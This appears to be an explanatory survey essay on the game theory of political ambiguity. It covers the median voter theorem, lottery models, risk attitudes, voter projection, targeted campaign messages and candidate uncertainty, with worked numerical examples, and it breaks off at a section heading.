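# Why candidates stay vague: uncertainty about voters, signals of character and reputational risk

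## The basic model of elections and the meanings of ambiguity

Political ambiguity is imprecision in what a candidate announces before an election. A candidate may promise "tax reform" without giving a rate, name a range of policies instead of one, or decline to discuss an issue at all. Since the late 1960s, economists and political scientists have studied ambiguity with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It interests them because many winning candidates are vague, although the standard model of elections implies that they should be clear.

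A recent example is Péter Magyar, whose Tisza party ended Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in power in Hungary on April 12, 2026. Tisza had published a 250-page programme a month earlier, but Ésik (2026), in *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán*, had still seen no detailed policy blueprints by the time of the victory, and judged this "strategic ambiguity" necessary to build a broad coalition of protest voters. According to Vatai's *Euphoria in Budapest*, published the same month, Magyar promised money for public services but stayed vague about what would follow from it, and gave no sign of departing from Orbán's labour policy. On the Pride parade, which Orbán's government had threatened to ban, he said only that he would restore the right to assembly. He was more specific on other issues, saying that Tisza would refuse the European Union's migration pact and keep the tax exemptions for mothers.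 Candidates thus choose issue by issue how vague to be. It is hard to tell from one election whether vagueness won Magyar any votes, since he was also helped by a stagnant economy, a run of government scandals and two years of rallies.

Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, give older examples from American history, including Andrew Jackson, who won in 1828 on a vague platform that held together people of very different views, and later Jimmy Carter, George H. W. Bush and Barack Obama in 2008. These examples are weak evidence that vagueness wins elections, because the losers were sometimes vague too. Asako (2019), in *Strategic Ambiguity with Probabilistic Voting*, gives the example of the 1968 campaign, in which Richard Nixon's position on the Vietnam War was "I have a plan" and his defeated opponent, Hubert Humphrey, stood for "law and order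 with justice".

### The Hotelling-Downs model

The standard model of elections began as a model of competition between shops. Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, imagined two sellers on a street, where customers pay to carry their purchases home. If one seller stays put, the other gains by moving right beside it, on the side with more customers. Hotelling thought that the Republicans and Democrats behaved the same way, making their platforms as alike as they could. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, built a theory of government on this idea. Parties in his theory are teams of people who want office for its income, prestige and power, and they choose policies to win votes. He placed political opinion on a scale from 0 on the left to 100 on the right.

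The version in use today rests on a short list of assumptions, which Osborne (1995), in *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule*, sets out:

- Policies lie on a single line.
- Each voter has one most-preferred policy, the voter's ideal point, and likes other policies less the further they lie from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.
- Two candidates care only about winning. They announce their platforms at the same time, and the winner must carry out what he or she announced.
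- Everyone votes, and votes for the nearer candidate.
- The candidates know where all the voters stand.

Suppose there are five voters, with ideal points at 10, 30, 45, 70 and 90. The median voter is the one at 45, with two voters on each side. Candidate A announces 30 and candidate B announces 70. The midpoint is 50, so A gets the voters at 10, 30 and 45 and wins by three votes to two. B would have won at 50, because the midpoint would then be 40 and the voter at 45 would vote for B. A could answer that with 46, and B could answer 46 with 45. Every other platform loses to 45 by at least three to two, so A's best reply is to announce 45 as well and tie.

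The winning platform is the median of the five ideal points, 45, not their average, 49. A candidate at 49 loses to one at 45. It also doesn't matter how extreme the outermost voters are. If the last voter's ideal point moved from 90 to 100, both candidates would still announce 45.

Osborne's general proof is nearly as short. A losing candidate can secure a tie by copying the other, so no outcome in which somebody loses is stable. If the two are tied anywhere except at the median, one of them can move to the median and win outright. The only Nash equilibrium, a pair of platforms from which neither candidate gains by moving alone, therefore has both candidates at the median. This result is the electoral form of the median voter theorem, which Duncan Black first derived in 1948.

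Scholars disagree about how robust the theorem is. Osborne finds it robust in several respects. The candidates still meet at the median if they announce their positions one after the other. They also meet there if they care about policy instead of office, provided that their own ideal points lie on opposite sides of the median and they know where the median is. But with two dimensions of policy, there is usually no median for them to meet at. Downs had already found another exception. The parties move apart if most voters are near the two ends of the scale and extremists stay at home when the parties look too similar. Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*, goes further and argues that almost any breach of the assumptions will produce some distance between the parties.

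How far apart candidates stand is a separate question from how vague they are. Two candidates at 20 and 80 may both be perfectly clear, and most of the literature on why parties differ does not explain why they are vague. Hotelling conflated the two questions. In the passage about parties that copy each other, he added that each candidate "pussyfoots" and "replies ambiguously to questions" for fear of losing votes. But a candidate who announces 45 to the five voters above has taken a definite position and would lose votes by retreating from it. Candidates in Hotelling's model could not be vague in any case, because they can only pick a point.

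Allowing candidates to be vague makes the puzzle worse. In the model in *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (Shepsle, 1972), candidates may offer either a single policy or a gamble over several, and if voters dislike risk, a majority prefers the median policy for certain to any such gamble. *On political ambiguity and anti-median platforms* (Tolvanen, 2024) still starts from the same mismatch. Deliberate ambiguity is common in political statements, but in the basic models it generally hurts the politician who uses it. At least one of the basic model's assumptions must therefore be wrong in a way that affects whether clarity wins. Candidates may not know where the median is, voters may be judging more than policy, or a promise may have consequences after election day.

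### Four ways to model a vague platform

Why candidates stay vague depends partly on what counts as a vague platform. Theorists disagree about this, and Asako distinguishes several definitions. For example, a candidate might have to say something about the health budget, which could grow by 2, 4 or 6 percent a year.

The oldest definition treats the platform as a lottery, a set of policies with a probability attached to each, and lets the candidate choose the probabilities. By careful wording, the candidate might lead voters to expect 2 percent with a probability of three in four and 6 percent with a probability of one in four. Richard Zeckhauser used lotteries in 1969, and Shepsle later did too. Candidates don't state probabilities in speeches, but Asako defends the definition by arguing that they can convey them through words and emphasis. For example, the Japanese prime minister Shinzo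 Abe said that he would raise the consumption tax in 2019 unless something like a severe financial crisis occurred. Because such crises are rare, voters could consider the rise likely but not certain.

In a second group of models, the candidate chooses a set of policies but does not control how likely voters think each one is. For instance, the candidate says "somewhere between 2 and 6 percent", and the modeller assumes that voters treat 2, 4 and 6 as equally likely. Amihai Glazer's 1990 model, in which candidates do not know the median voter's position, belongs to this group. Asako thinks that real candidates fall between these two definitions, with some but never full control over what voters expect.

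The third possibility is that a candidate announces nothing. Adam Meirowitz treats this silence as ambiguity in a 2005 model of primary elections. Voters must then rely on whatever else they believe about the candidate.

The last definition, which Alberto Alesina and Alex Cukierman used in 1990, places the vagueness in a politician's record rather than in announcements. Voters see the result of a policy plus random noise, and the politician chooses how much noise there is. If health spending grew by 4 percent and the noise is never more than a quarter of a point, voters know almost exactly what the government intended. If the noise can reach three points, the government could have intended anything from 1 to 7 percent, so a politician with unpopular aims can conceal them. This is fairly far from the everyday meaning of a vague promise, but it captures politicians' wish to hide their real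 preferences.

These differences affect the results. Shepsle's theorem concerns a lottery whose odds are the same for every voter. Tolvanen's candidate announces a set, "not the median", without saying whether that means left or right. In the health example, this candidate rules out only 4 percent. Tolvanen also assumes that voters expect a candidate's tastes to resemble their own. A voter who wants 2 percent then thinks 2 is the likelier outcome, while a voter who wants 6 thinks 6 is likelier, so they face different lotteries after hearing the same statement. Under those conditions, the vague candidate can beat a clear one at the median, even when voters are moderately averse to risk. A proof that vagueness wins or loses therefore applies to the kind of vagueness it models and may not apply to other kinds.

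### Voter uncertainty and mixed strategies

Tomz and Van Houweling distinguish ambiguity, an attribute of the position a candidate takes, from the uncertainty it may cause, which is a voter's state of mind. In Grofman's list of Downs's assumptions, one is that candidates' positions are well defined and another is that every voter estimates them accurately. Either assumption can fail without the other. A candidate may publish an exact tax rate that most people never hear about, and a voter may feel sure of a vague candidate's position because she supposes the candidate agrees with her.

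The confusion has done some damage in empirical work. One older method, which James Campbell used in 1983, was to ask many people where a candidate stood and measure uncertainty by the spread of their answers. But the spread is zero when everyone guesses 50 with no confidence, and large when half are certain of 20 and half are certain of 80. Asking people directly how sure they are is better, though it still mixes the candidate's vagueness with the voter's inattention. Tomz and Van Houweling avoided this problem by varying the precision of candidates' statements in survey experiments.

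A vague platform also differs from a mixed strategy, in which a candidate chooses at random among precise platforms. In a mixed strategy, the choice is made before the election and voters know the result when they vote, whereas a vague platform leaves the choice until after the election, as Asako points out.

The voter at 70 may vote differently depending on whether a candidate tosses a coin to choose a policy before announcing it or after taking office. Suppose a rival stands at the median, 45, and the candidate tosses the coin in private, then announces either 30 or 70. If the announcement is 70, she supports the candidate. If it is 30, she votes for the rival, who is 25 points away from her instead of 40. Now suppose the candidate announces "30 or 70, and I will toss the coin in office". She has to judge the gamble as a whole. Its average distance from her is 20 points, which is less than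 25, so she votes for it if she minds every point of distance equally. If the candidate wins, half of the time she gets a policy of 30, which she would have voted against had she seen it in advance.

The model in *Signaling Character in Electoral Competition* (Kartik and McAfee, 2007) depends on mixed strategies, in which candidates choose platforms at random. Real candidates presumably do not do this, and Kartik and McAfee interpret the mixed strategies as a description of what other people know. Each candidate may have a definite reason for choosing a platform, but the reason is private, so the choice looks random to the opponent and the electorate. Candidates in the model are unpredictable but never vague, because each one chooses a definite platform.

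### Signals and Bayes' rule

If voters cannot predict a platform, they may learn something from seeing it. The tool for working out how much is Bayes' rule, and a used-car market shows how it operates. Of 100 dealers, 40 sell sound cars and 60 sell bad ones, and a buyer cannot tell which is which. All 40 of the sound dealers offer a guarantee, and so do 20 of the others. Before hearing about any guarantee, a buyer gives a dealer a 40 percent chance of being sound. Once a dealer offers one, the buyer knows that this is one of 60 dealers, of whom 40 are sound, and the chance rises to two in three. In symbols,

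P(sound | guarantee) = (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 2/3.

This revised probability is the buyer's posterior belief. For a dealer who offers no guarantee it is zero.

The example so far has taken the dealers' behaviour as given. In a signalling game they choose it, knowing what buyers will conclude. Suppose a sound car is worth $9,000 and a bad one nothing, and buyers pay $9,000 times their posterior belief that the car is sound. A car with a guarantee then sells for $6,000. Honouring the guarantee costs a sound dealer nothing. If it costs a bad dealer $6,000 in repairs, that dealer earns nothing with or without a guarantee, so 20 of the 60 bad dealers can go on offering one. If repairs cost only $4,000, each bad dealer without a guarantee would gain $2,000 by offering one. More of them would do so, and buyers would trust guarantees less, until 50 of the 60 offered them. The posterior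 belief is then 40 in 90, the price is $4,000, and bad dealers are again indifferent.

An equilibrium of a signalling game, called a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, therefore has to satisfy two conditions. Each sender must be doing the best they can, given what the audience will believe, and those beliefs must follow by Bayes' rule from what the senders actually do. In Kartik and McAfee's election model, candidates who are free to choose their platforms must pick the ones that give them the best chance of winning, given what voters will infer, and the voters' inferences must be right on average. Bayes' rule gives no answer for a signal that nobody was expected to send, because the calculation would divide by zero. If every candidate is expected to state a position and one stays silent, the modeller has to decide on other grounds what voters infer from the silence.

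## When a vague platform can beat a clear one at the median

Shepsle's theorem is that a clear median platform beats any lottery when voters dislike risk. The proof has two steps. First, a risk-averse voter, by definition, would rather have the lottery's average policy for certain than the lottery itself. Second, a majority of voters likes the median policy at least as well as that average, because no single policy beats the median. Everyone in that majority therefore prefers the median to the lottery.

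The five voters again have ideal points at 10, 30, 45, 70 and 90. One candidate announces the median, 45. The other announces "30 or 70", and voters consider the two equally likely. Models commonly represent risk aversion by making a voter's loss the square of the distance between the policy and her ideal point, so a miss of 40 points counts four times as much as a miss of 20. The voter at 70 then loses 625 if the policy is 45. Under the gamble she loses either 1,600 or nothing, an average of 800, so she votes for the clear candidate. Only the voter at 90 prefers the gamble, and only slightly, so the vague candidate loses by four votes to one.

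If the loss instead grows with the square root of the distance, each further point away from a voter's ideal matters less than the one before. This makes voters risk-seeking when all the possible policies lie on the same side of their ideal point, and the same vague candidate now wins by three votes to two.

| Voter's ideal point | Squared loss from 45 | Squared loss from "30 or 70" | Square-root loss from 45 | Square-root loss from "30 or 70" |
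|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,225 | 2,000 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| 30 | 225 | 800 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 45 | 0 | 425 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 70 | 625 | 800 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 90 | 2,025 | 2,000 | 6.7 | 6.1 |

The vague candidate wins here without the median voter, who will always prefer 45 for certain to a gamble.

Zeckhauser (1969), in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, gave an early example of a vague platform beating a clear one, with three voters and three policies. In *The Strategy of Ambiguity*, Shepsle extended the idea to policies on a line, with an incumbent who could announce only single policies and a challenger who could announce only lotteries. Jensen (2007), in *Projection Effects and Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition*, summarises the result that the challenger can beat an incumbent at the median if a majority of voters are risk-seeking over a range of policies that includes the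 median.

But a lottery that beats the median may itself lose to another lottery. Aragones and Postlewaite (1999), in *Ambiguity in Election Games*, cite a theorem Peter Fishburn proved in 1972, which shows that if both candidates may choose any lottery, every vague platform loses to some other platform. Voters' appetite for risk can therefore explain why a clear candidate at the median is vulnerable, but not, by itself, why two competing candidates would both settle on being vague.

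It is also unclear how many voters are risk-seeking. Callander and Wilson (2008), in *Context-dependent voting and political ambiguity*, cite three studies of American voters and conclude that voters are, on average, somewhat averse to risk. Osborne was less comfortable with that assumption, because it makes extremists very sensitive to small differences between moderates. With squared losses, a move from 45 to 50 reduces the loss of the voter at 90 by 425 but changes the median voter's by only 25. It seems odd that the extremist should care seventeen times as much about such a small change. Yuichiro Kamada and Fuhito Kojima suggested in 2014 that voters are risk-averse about the economy, as they are about their own money, but perhaps risk-seeking about moral and religious questions. An opponent of abortion, for example, might regard any legal abortion as nearly as bad as a fully permissive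 law.

### Risk-seeking voters in three groups

Asako works out what candidates would do if voters were risk-seeking. There are three policies (left, centre and right) and three groups of voters, none of them a majority. Each voter gets a payoff of 1 from their favourite policy, v from their second choice and 0 from their last. Left and right voters rank the centre second. If v is below one half, they are risk-seeking, because they prefer an even chance of their best or worst policy to the certainty of the centre.

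Suppose one candidate offers the centre and the other offers even odds of left and right. At v = 0.6, left and right voters get 0.6 from the centre and 0.5 from the lottery, so everyone votes for the centre. At v = 0.4, the centre gives them only 0.4, so both groups choose the lottery and together outvote the centrists.

However, the lottery's success doesn't last. The table shows each group's expected benefit from four platforms when v = 0.4 and centrists prefer left to right.

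| Platform | Left voters | Centrists | Right voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for certain | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Left 1/2, right 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Left 2/3, centre 1/3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Centre 2/3, right 1/3 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Each platform loses to the one below it, and the last loses to the first. A candidate can always beat the opponent's platform by shifting probability away from one group's favourite policy and splitting it between the favourites of the other two, so no pair of platforms is stable when v is below one half.

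Asako gets a stable result by making votes less predictable. In this version, voters also care about things other than policy, so that a slightly better platform wins over a few members of a group instead of all of them, and each candidate tries to maximise votes. The left and right groups are equally large, and centrists dislike left and right equally. Both candidates can then settle on even odds of left and right, provided that the centrists' share of the electorate is at most

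(1 − 2v) / (3 − 4v).

At v = 0.25 this limit is one quarter. In an example with 100 voters, 25 of them centrists, both candidates offer even odds of left and right. If one candidate moves ten percentage points of probability to the centre, five from each side, each centrist gains 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. Each of the other 75 voters loses five points of probability on their favourite policy and gains ten points on one worth a quarter as much, a net loss of 0.025. The centrists' total gain (25 × 0.075) and the others' total loss (75 × 0.025) are both 1.875, so with one more centrist the move would win votes. The limit falls to one seventh at v = 0.4, and even at v = 0, when the second-best policy is worth nothing, it is only one third. Vagueness of this kind therefore needs an electorate with a fairly small centre.

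The same conditions also allow clear platforms. Kamada and Kojima found another equilibrium in which one candidate promises left for certain and the other promises right. A candidate whose opponent offers even odds of left and right would do just as well with a clear promise of left, because the extra votes from the left would make up for those lost on the right. So the theory better explains why candidates abandon the centre than why they are vague.

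Asako offers Japan's debate about revising its 1947 constitution, which forbids the country to hold military power, as a possible example. In a 2017 poll by the broadcaster NHK, 43 percent favoured revision and 34 percent opposed it. The governing Liberal Democratic Party gave the subject half a page or less in its 2012 and 2014 manifestos. In 2017 it gave the subject about two of 38 pages and promised a revision, but stayed vague about the details. Its manifestos heavily stressed economic policy. This pattern fits a divided electorate that is risk-seeking about the constitution and risk-averse about the economy. But nobody has measured v for either issue, and Asako leaves the question of which issues have a low v to future research.

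The proof that the median platform wins relies on other assumptions besides risk aversion. The lottery must have an average policy that a candidate could offer instead. Voters must rate each candidate separately, hear the same platform and agree on how likely each of its possible meanings is. Other theorists have dropped these assumptions one at a time.

### Choices with no average policy

Aragones and Postlewaite consider an election about which of three equally large cities should become the capital. People want their own city above all and care little which of the other two wins. Suppose the cities lie along a road in the order West, Middle, East, and people get 1 if their own city wins, 0.1 if their second choice wins and 0 if their last choice wins. Middle beats either of the other cities by two to one, because people in both West and East rank it second.

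A candidate known to favour Middle can still lose to a rival who rules out Middle and says the choice between West and East is open. People in West and East, who make up two thirds of the voters, prefer the rival because an even chance of getting the capital is worth 0.5 to them, while the certainty of their second choice, Middle, is worth 0.1.

The arithmetic is the same as in Asako's example with v = 0.1, but the number means something different here. Middle is a separate city, not an average of West and East, so people in West may prefer the gamble simply because they badly want the capital, even if they are cautious about everything else. Aragones and Postlewaite call such preferences intense. If the policies were instead tax rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent, a voter who preferred the gamble between 10 and 30 to a certain 20 would be choosing risk for its own sake.

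Fishburn's theorem still applies here, so something must stop the candidates from answering each other with new lotteries for ever. Aragones and Postlewaite assume that voters know roughly which city each candidate prefers, and that a candidate can shift their beliefs only so far, through things like endorsements or a voting record. Suppose the candidate who favours Middle can't persuade voters that the chance of Middle is below 60 percent, while a rival who favours West can persuade them that the chance of West is only 50 percent. The rival then wins with "West or East". Even if the first candidate promised West all of the remaining 40 percent, people in West would get only 0.46, against 0.5 from the rival. When the candidates don't know exactly how intense voters' preferences are, the model has an equilibrium in which both are as vague as voters will believe, provided neither can persuade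 voters that the probability of their favourite is below one half.

More parties make vagueness harder to sustain. If the smallest group of voters with a common favourite makes up 10 percent of the electorate and there are eleven parties, at least one party must be getting less than 10 percent of the vote. That party could promise some neglected group exactly what it wants and win all of that group's votes. With enough parties, every group has a party that clearly promises its favourite policy, and nobody votes for a vague platform. More possible policies make vagueness easier to sustain. With dozens of candidate cities and few parties, a party could again say that it doesn't know where the capital should go, except that it shouldn't be in any city the other parties have named.

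This explanation is most convincing for choices that cannot be split, such as the site of a capital. It is weaker for budgets and tax rates, where candidates can offer a compromise and voters can compare it with the gamble. The assumed limit on what voters will believe is reasonable, since nobody believes everything a candidate says. But the result depends on how tight that limit is for each candidate, which the model takes as given.

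### Judging candidates against each other

Voters in the basic model give each candidate a score that doesn't depend on who else is running. Callander and Wilson drop this assumption. Psychologists have found that people often judge an option by comparing it with the others, and that differences seem larger when the options are close to what they want. A voter would notice the difference between candidates one and two units from her ideal point, but would hardly notice the difference between candidates 99 and 100 units away.

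In their model, a voter's score for a candidate has two parts. One is the usual loss from distance, which they square, so voters are risk-averse in the ordinary sense. The other is a comparison with the rival. When the candidate is at distance d from the voter and the rival is at distance e, the comparison is worth

e / (d + e) − 1/2

to the candidate, and the same amount with the opposite sign to the rival. A weight, δ, determines how much the comparison counts. If both platforms are clear, it changes nothing about whom a voter prefers, because the nearer candidate wins on both parts.

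A vague platform can change which candidate a voter prefers. Suppose one candidate stands at 0 and the other promises "−1 or 1" with even odds. For a voter at −1, the clear candidate is one unit away and the vague one is either zero or two units away. The comparison gives the vague candidate 1/2 in the good case and −1/6 in the bad case, or 1/6 on average. The squared loss averages 2 for the vague candidate and is 1 for the clear one. The comparison, which has weight δ, counts once for one candidate and once against the other, so the voter prefers the vague candidate if 2δ × 1/6 exceeds 1, or δ > 3. The same holds for a voter at 1, so the vague candidate can win both of them while losing the voter in the middle.

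In their full model of an election, vagueness needs less weight than this. The candidates' own ideal points are −1 and 1, and the median voter is at 0. If δ is between about 0.41 and 3.96, there is an equilibrium in which both candidates are vague. Each offers even odds of the median policy and a policy on their own side, √(8 − 2δ)/4 away from the median. At δ = 0.5, for example, one candidate promises "0 or 0.66" and the other "0 or −0.66". Observers could reasonably describe these candidates as nearly identical or as far apart.

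Voters are worse off in this equilibrium, although their own taste for vagueness produces it. When δ = 0.5, candidates who had to be clear would stand at 0.35 and −0.35, and the median voter's expected loss from policy would be 0.125, compared with 0.22 when candidates are vague. Callander and Wilson conclude that voters would benefit from a rule requiring candidates to be precise.

The equilibrium also depends on the candidates' motives. If they only wanted to win, either one could copy the other's vague platform, move one of its two policies slightly towards the median and win more often. Candidates who care about policy resist this because they don't want to promise a policy on the far side of the median from their own ideal point.

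It is well established that shoppers compare options, and Callander and Wilson report that their earlier study found that comparison affects voting and turnout too. But that study dealt with clear platforms. No one knows how large δ is when voters face vague ones, and if it is below about 0.4, candidates are clear in equilibrium.

### Reading one's own views into a vague platform

Voters may also disagree about what a vague promise means. Jensen considers projection, the tendency to believe that people one likes share one's opinions. In this model, voters like or dislike a candidate for reasons unrelated to policy, such as personality. A voter who likes the candidate expects a vague promise to lead to a policy close to the one she wants, while a voter who dislikes the candidate expects a policy far from it. A clear platform leaves no room for projection, because nobody expects a policy that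 the candidate has ruled out.

Suppose the median voter is at 0, and a popular candidate promises a policy somewhere between −1 and 1. A neutral voter treats every point in that range as equally likely. Suppose a voter who likes the candidate gives a probability of 0.2 to the point nearest her ideal and spreads the other 0.8 evenly over the range. Voters who like the candidate and whose ideals lie to the right of the range then expect a policy of 0.2 on average, and those with ideals to the left expect −0.2. Both groups think the candidate is closer to them than a clear rival at 0.

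Risk-averse voters still dislike the spread of possible policies, but the candidate can narrow the range until the benefit from projection outweighs that dislike. With squared losses, halving the width of the range halves the benefit but cuts the harm from risk to a quarter. Jensen therefore proves that a candidate whom a majority likes always beats a clear rival at the median by being slightly vague, however much voters dislike risk. A few admirers may be enough if nobody dislikes the candidate. The candidate then places the range slightly to one side of the median, such as the right, and wins the neutral voters on that side because most of the range is nearer to them than the rival's position is. Admirers elsewhere supply the rest of the majority.

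A rival who can move is much harder to beat. In the example, the rival could announce exactly 0.2. Voters to the right of the range get the same average policy from the rival without any risk, so they switch. The median voter expects the popular candidate to choose 0 with probability 0.2 and anything in the range otherwise, so her average squared loss is 0.8 × 1/3, or 0.27. Her loss from the rival's platform is only 0.04, so she switches too, and the rival wins.

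The popular candidate can keep the median voter only if projection is stronger. If α is the probability that admirers assign to the point nearest their own ideal, (1 − α)/3 must be smaller than α², which requires α to be above about 0.43. In another version of the model, admirers shift probability towards the nearer half of the range, and they must assign about 88 percent to that half. Below these thresholds the model has no equilibrium, even if everyone likes one candidate and nobody likes the other, so it can't be used to predict what the candidates will do.

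The evidence for projection is also thin. Many surveys find that people place candidates they like close to their own positions. But people may like those candidates because they already agree with them, or the candidates may have persuaded them. Jensen cites a 2002 review by the psychologist Jon Krosnick of studies that tried to separate these explanations by interviewing the same people several times. Those studies found no compelling evidence of projection.

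The voters in Tolvanen's model also expect a candidate's tastes to resemble their own, but with good reason. A common influence, such as a recession or a scandal, shifts everyone's tastes in the same direction, and nobody can observe the shift directly. A voter's own opinion is therefore some evidence about what other people think, including the candidates.

Suppose the shift is equally likely to go left or right. If it goes left, 45 percent of people are on the left, 15 percent on the right and 40 percent in the centre. If it goes right, the first two figures change places. By Bayes' rule, a person on the left concludes that the shift went left with a probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or three quarters. A candidate now rules out the centre without saying anything more. After a shift to the left, three quarters of people outside the centre are on the left, and after a shift to the right,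 one quarter are. The voter therefore thinks that the candidate is on the left with probability

3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.625.

A voter on the right is equally confident that the candidate is on the right. If voters on the left and right get 1 from their favourite policy and 0 from the opposite one, they will support the vague candidate as long as they value the centre at less than 0.625. Risk-averse voters value the centre at more than 0.5, so the candidate can win over those who are only moderately risk-averse. Together, the left and right make up 60 percent of voters whichever way the shift went, enough to defeat a clear centrist.

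In general, if p is the share of the larger outer group and q the share of the smaller, the centre must be worth no more than (p² + q²)/(p + q)². With shares of 35 and 25 percent instead of 45 and 15, the limit is only 0.51, because a voter's own opinion then reveals little about the candidate's, so voters will choose the vague candidate only if they are barely averse to risk. Accurate polls can have the same effect by showing voters which way opinion has moved, but polls of voting intentions alone do not.

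The model also has an equilibrium in which all candidates say where they stand. Tolvanen argues that it is fragile, because a candidate who unexpectedly announced "not the centre" would appeal to both sides. Candidates on the left or right have the strongest reason to do this against a known centrist, because they would almost certainly lose if they took a clear position. In a laboratory version of the game, participants away from the centre chose vague platforms more often when they knew they faced a centrist.

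Tolvanen gives Donald Trump's first victory as an example. Before the 2016 election, close to 20 percent of American voters thought Trump had liberal views, about twice the figure for earlier Republican candidates. Fewer than half called him conservative, but 68 percent did by 2020. These polls show that voters disagreed about a vague candidate and that the disagreement shrank once they had seen him govern. But the totals don't show whether the people who thought Trump liberal were liberals themselves, which the theory requires. Even if they were, they might have liked Trump for other reasons and assumed he agreed with them, which would fit Jensen's theory as well.

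The Austrian Freedom Party is a second example, and shows what can happen after such a victory. It won almost 27 percent of the vote in 1999, partly by attracting blue-collar workers with its stand against immigration. In government it had to take positions on the economy, and its free-market reforms alienated many of these workers. Its vote fell to 10 percent in 2002. One would expect such losses under Tolvanen's model, because the winner carries out a policy that some supporters like even less than the centre. But the party had also split by then, so it is hard to say how much of the loss came from disappointed expectations.

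The voters' inference in this model is reasonable when a shared event has moved opinion and the candidate is new to politics. It is less reasonable when the candidate is an established politician, whose record predicts future policy better than a voter's own opinions do.

### Different messages for different voters

A campaign can also make voters disagree by telling them different things. In 1960, John F. Kennedy's campaign sent African American churches two million copies of a pamphlet about his support for civil rights. In 2004, George W. Bush's campaign used direct mail to tell evangelical households that he opposed gay marriage. Titova (2025) opens *Targeted Advertising in Elections* with these cases and asks when private messages can win an election that a public campaign could not.

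In Titova's main example, the current policy is 0 and a challenger would replace it with a policy x between −1 and 1. The challenger knows x, but voters consider every value equally likely. Left voters have an ideal point of −0.2 and right voters one of 0.4, and the challenger needs votes from both groups to win. Messages must be true but may be incomplete. A challenger whose policy is 0.1 may say "between −0.4 and 0.2" but not "below zero".

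The challenger cannot win with public messages. If losses are squared, a voter with ideal point b gains 2bx − x² when policy moves from 0 to x. Because x² is never negative, left voters can gain on average only if they expect x to be negative, and right voters only if they expect it to be positive. A public message gives both groups the same expectation, so at least one of them votes against the challenger. This is the same result as in the benchmark, with the current policy replacing the median platform.

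Private messages can give the two groups different expectations. The challenger tells left voters whether x is between −0.4 and 0.2, and tells right voters whether it is between −0.4 and 0.8. After hearing "yes", left voters expect −0.1 on average and right voters expect 0.2. Each group is just willing to vote for the challenger, even after allowing for the risk. Both hear "yes" if x is between −0.4 and 0.2. This range covers 0.6 of the 2 units of possible policies, so the challenger's chance of winning rises from 0 to 30 percent.

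All of the messages are true, and the voters know that the challenger is leaving things out. Yet almost every one of these victories depends on votes from a group that would have voted differently if it had known x. When x is −0.3, right voters help elect someone who will move policy away from them, and when x is 0.1, left voters do the same. More extreme voters are easier to win over this way because they are less satisfied with the current policy. If the right voters' ideal point moves from 0.4 to 0.5, the challenger's chance of winning rises to about 34 percent.

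Titova's explanation requires the least unusual voter preferences of any in this section. Voters are risk-averse, judge each candidate separately and draw correct conclusions from what they hear. The demanding assumptions are about the campaign. Its messages have to be facts that voters can verify, because voters would have no reason to believe unsupported promises. Neither group of voters can find out what the other has heard. And only the challenger can target voters. If both candidates do it equally well, each has a reason to reveal what the other conceals, and voters end up fully informed. The theory is therefore less plausible for a contest between two well-funded parties than for one in which one campaign has much better data. It also suggests a remedy, which is to make every political advertisement public. Left and right voters would then have the same information, and a challenger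 who needed both groups could no longer win by telling each a different part of the truth.

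## Not knowing what the median voter wants

The basic model assumes that candidates know where all voters stand. Real candidates rely on polls, and *Electoral Competition With Private Information* (Chan, 2001) lists some of the weaknesses of polling. Pollsters with large samples cannot ask questions in depth, the wording of a question can affect the answers, and even the best poll captures opinion only at one moment. Candidates also need to know who will turn out. *The Impact of Political Uncertainty* (Baumann and Svec, 2016) reports that turnout among Ohio's registered voters was 63.65 percent in 2000 and 71.77 percent in 2008. With about 7.7 million people registered, the difference is more than 600,000 votes in a closely contested state.

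Amihai Glazer based a theory of ambiguity on candidates' uncertainty about what most voters want in a 1990 article in the *American Political Science Review*. According to Asako, Glazer found that candidates who are uncertain about the median voter's position may prefer to stay ambiguous, even though voters would rather have a clearer platform. Vagueness must then help candidates in some way other than by pleasing voters, which distinguishes this explanation from those that rely on voters' taste for risk.

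### Whether uncertainty is enough

Suppose the median is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and neither candidate knows more than that. Both will announce 0. A candidate who moved to 0.5 while the rival stayed at 0 would win only if the median turned out to be 1, a one-in-three chance. Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani (2003), in *Private Polling in Elections*, call the general version of this result a folk theorem. If two office-motivated candidates share the same beliefs about the median, both announce the point where the true median is equally likely to be on either side. They take different positions only under other assumptions. For example, Bruter, Erikson and Strauss (2010), in *Uncertain candidates, valence, and the dynamics of candidate position-taking*, illustrate how candidates leave the median when they are uncertain about its location, care about policy and differ in valence, their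 appeal apart from policy. Even then, they may state their positions clearly.

In this example, a vague platform loses to a clear one whether the median voter is at −1, 0 or 1. Suppose one candidate promises "−1 or 1" with even odds, the other promises 0, and a voter's loss is the squared distance between her position and the policy. If the median voter is at 0, her expected loss is 1 under the vague platform and 0 under the clear one. If she is at −1 or 1, it is 2 under the vague platform and 1 under the clear one.

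More generally, let m be the median voter's ideal point, and let a lottery have an average policy of μ and a variance of s². The variance is the average squared distance of the possible policies from μ. The median voter's expected loss from the lottery is

(m − μ)² + s²,

while her loss from a precise promise of μ is only (m − μ)². The difference, s², is the same wherever the median turns out to be.

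By Shepsle's theorem, the median policy beats any lottery when voters dislike risk, but a candidate has to know where the median is to use this result. A candidate who doesn't know can still replace a vague platform with its average policy. This loses no votes, whatever the rival announces, as long as voters are risk-averse, and it doesn't require squared losses. So when voters dislike risk, uncertainty about the median does not by itself give candidates a reason to be vague.

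However, this argument assumes that the odds in the lottery don't depend on the median. The candidate who promises "−1 or 1" is as likely to choose −1 when voters want 1 as when they want −1. A candidate who found out what voters wanted before choosing could do much better. The candidate might find out after the election, in which case voters would have to trust the winner with the choice, or during the campaign, in time to announce a clear platform.

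### Waiting for information about voters

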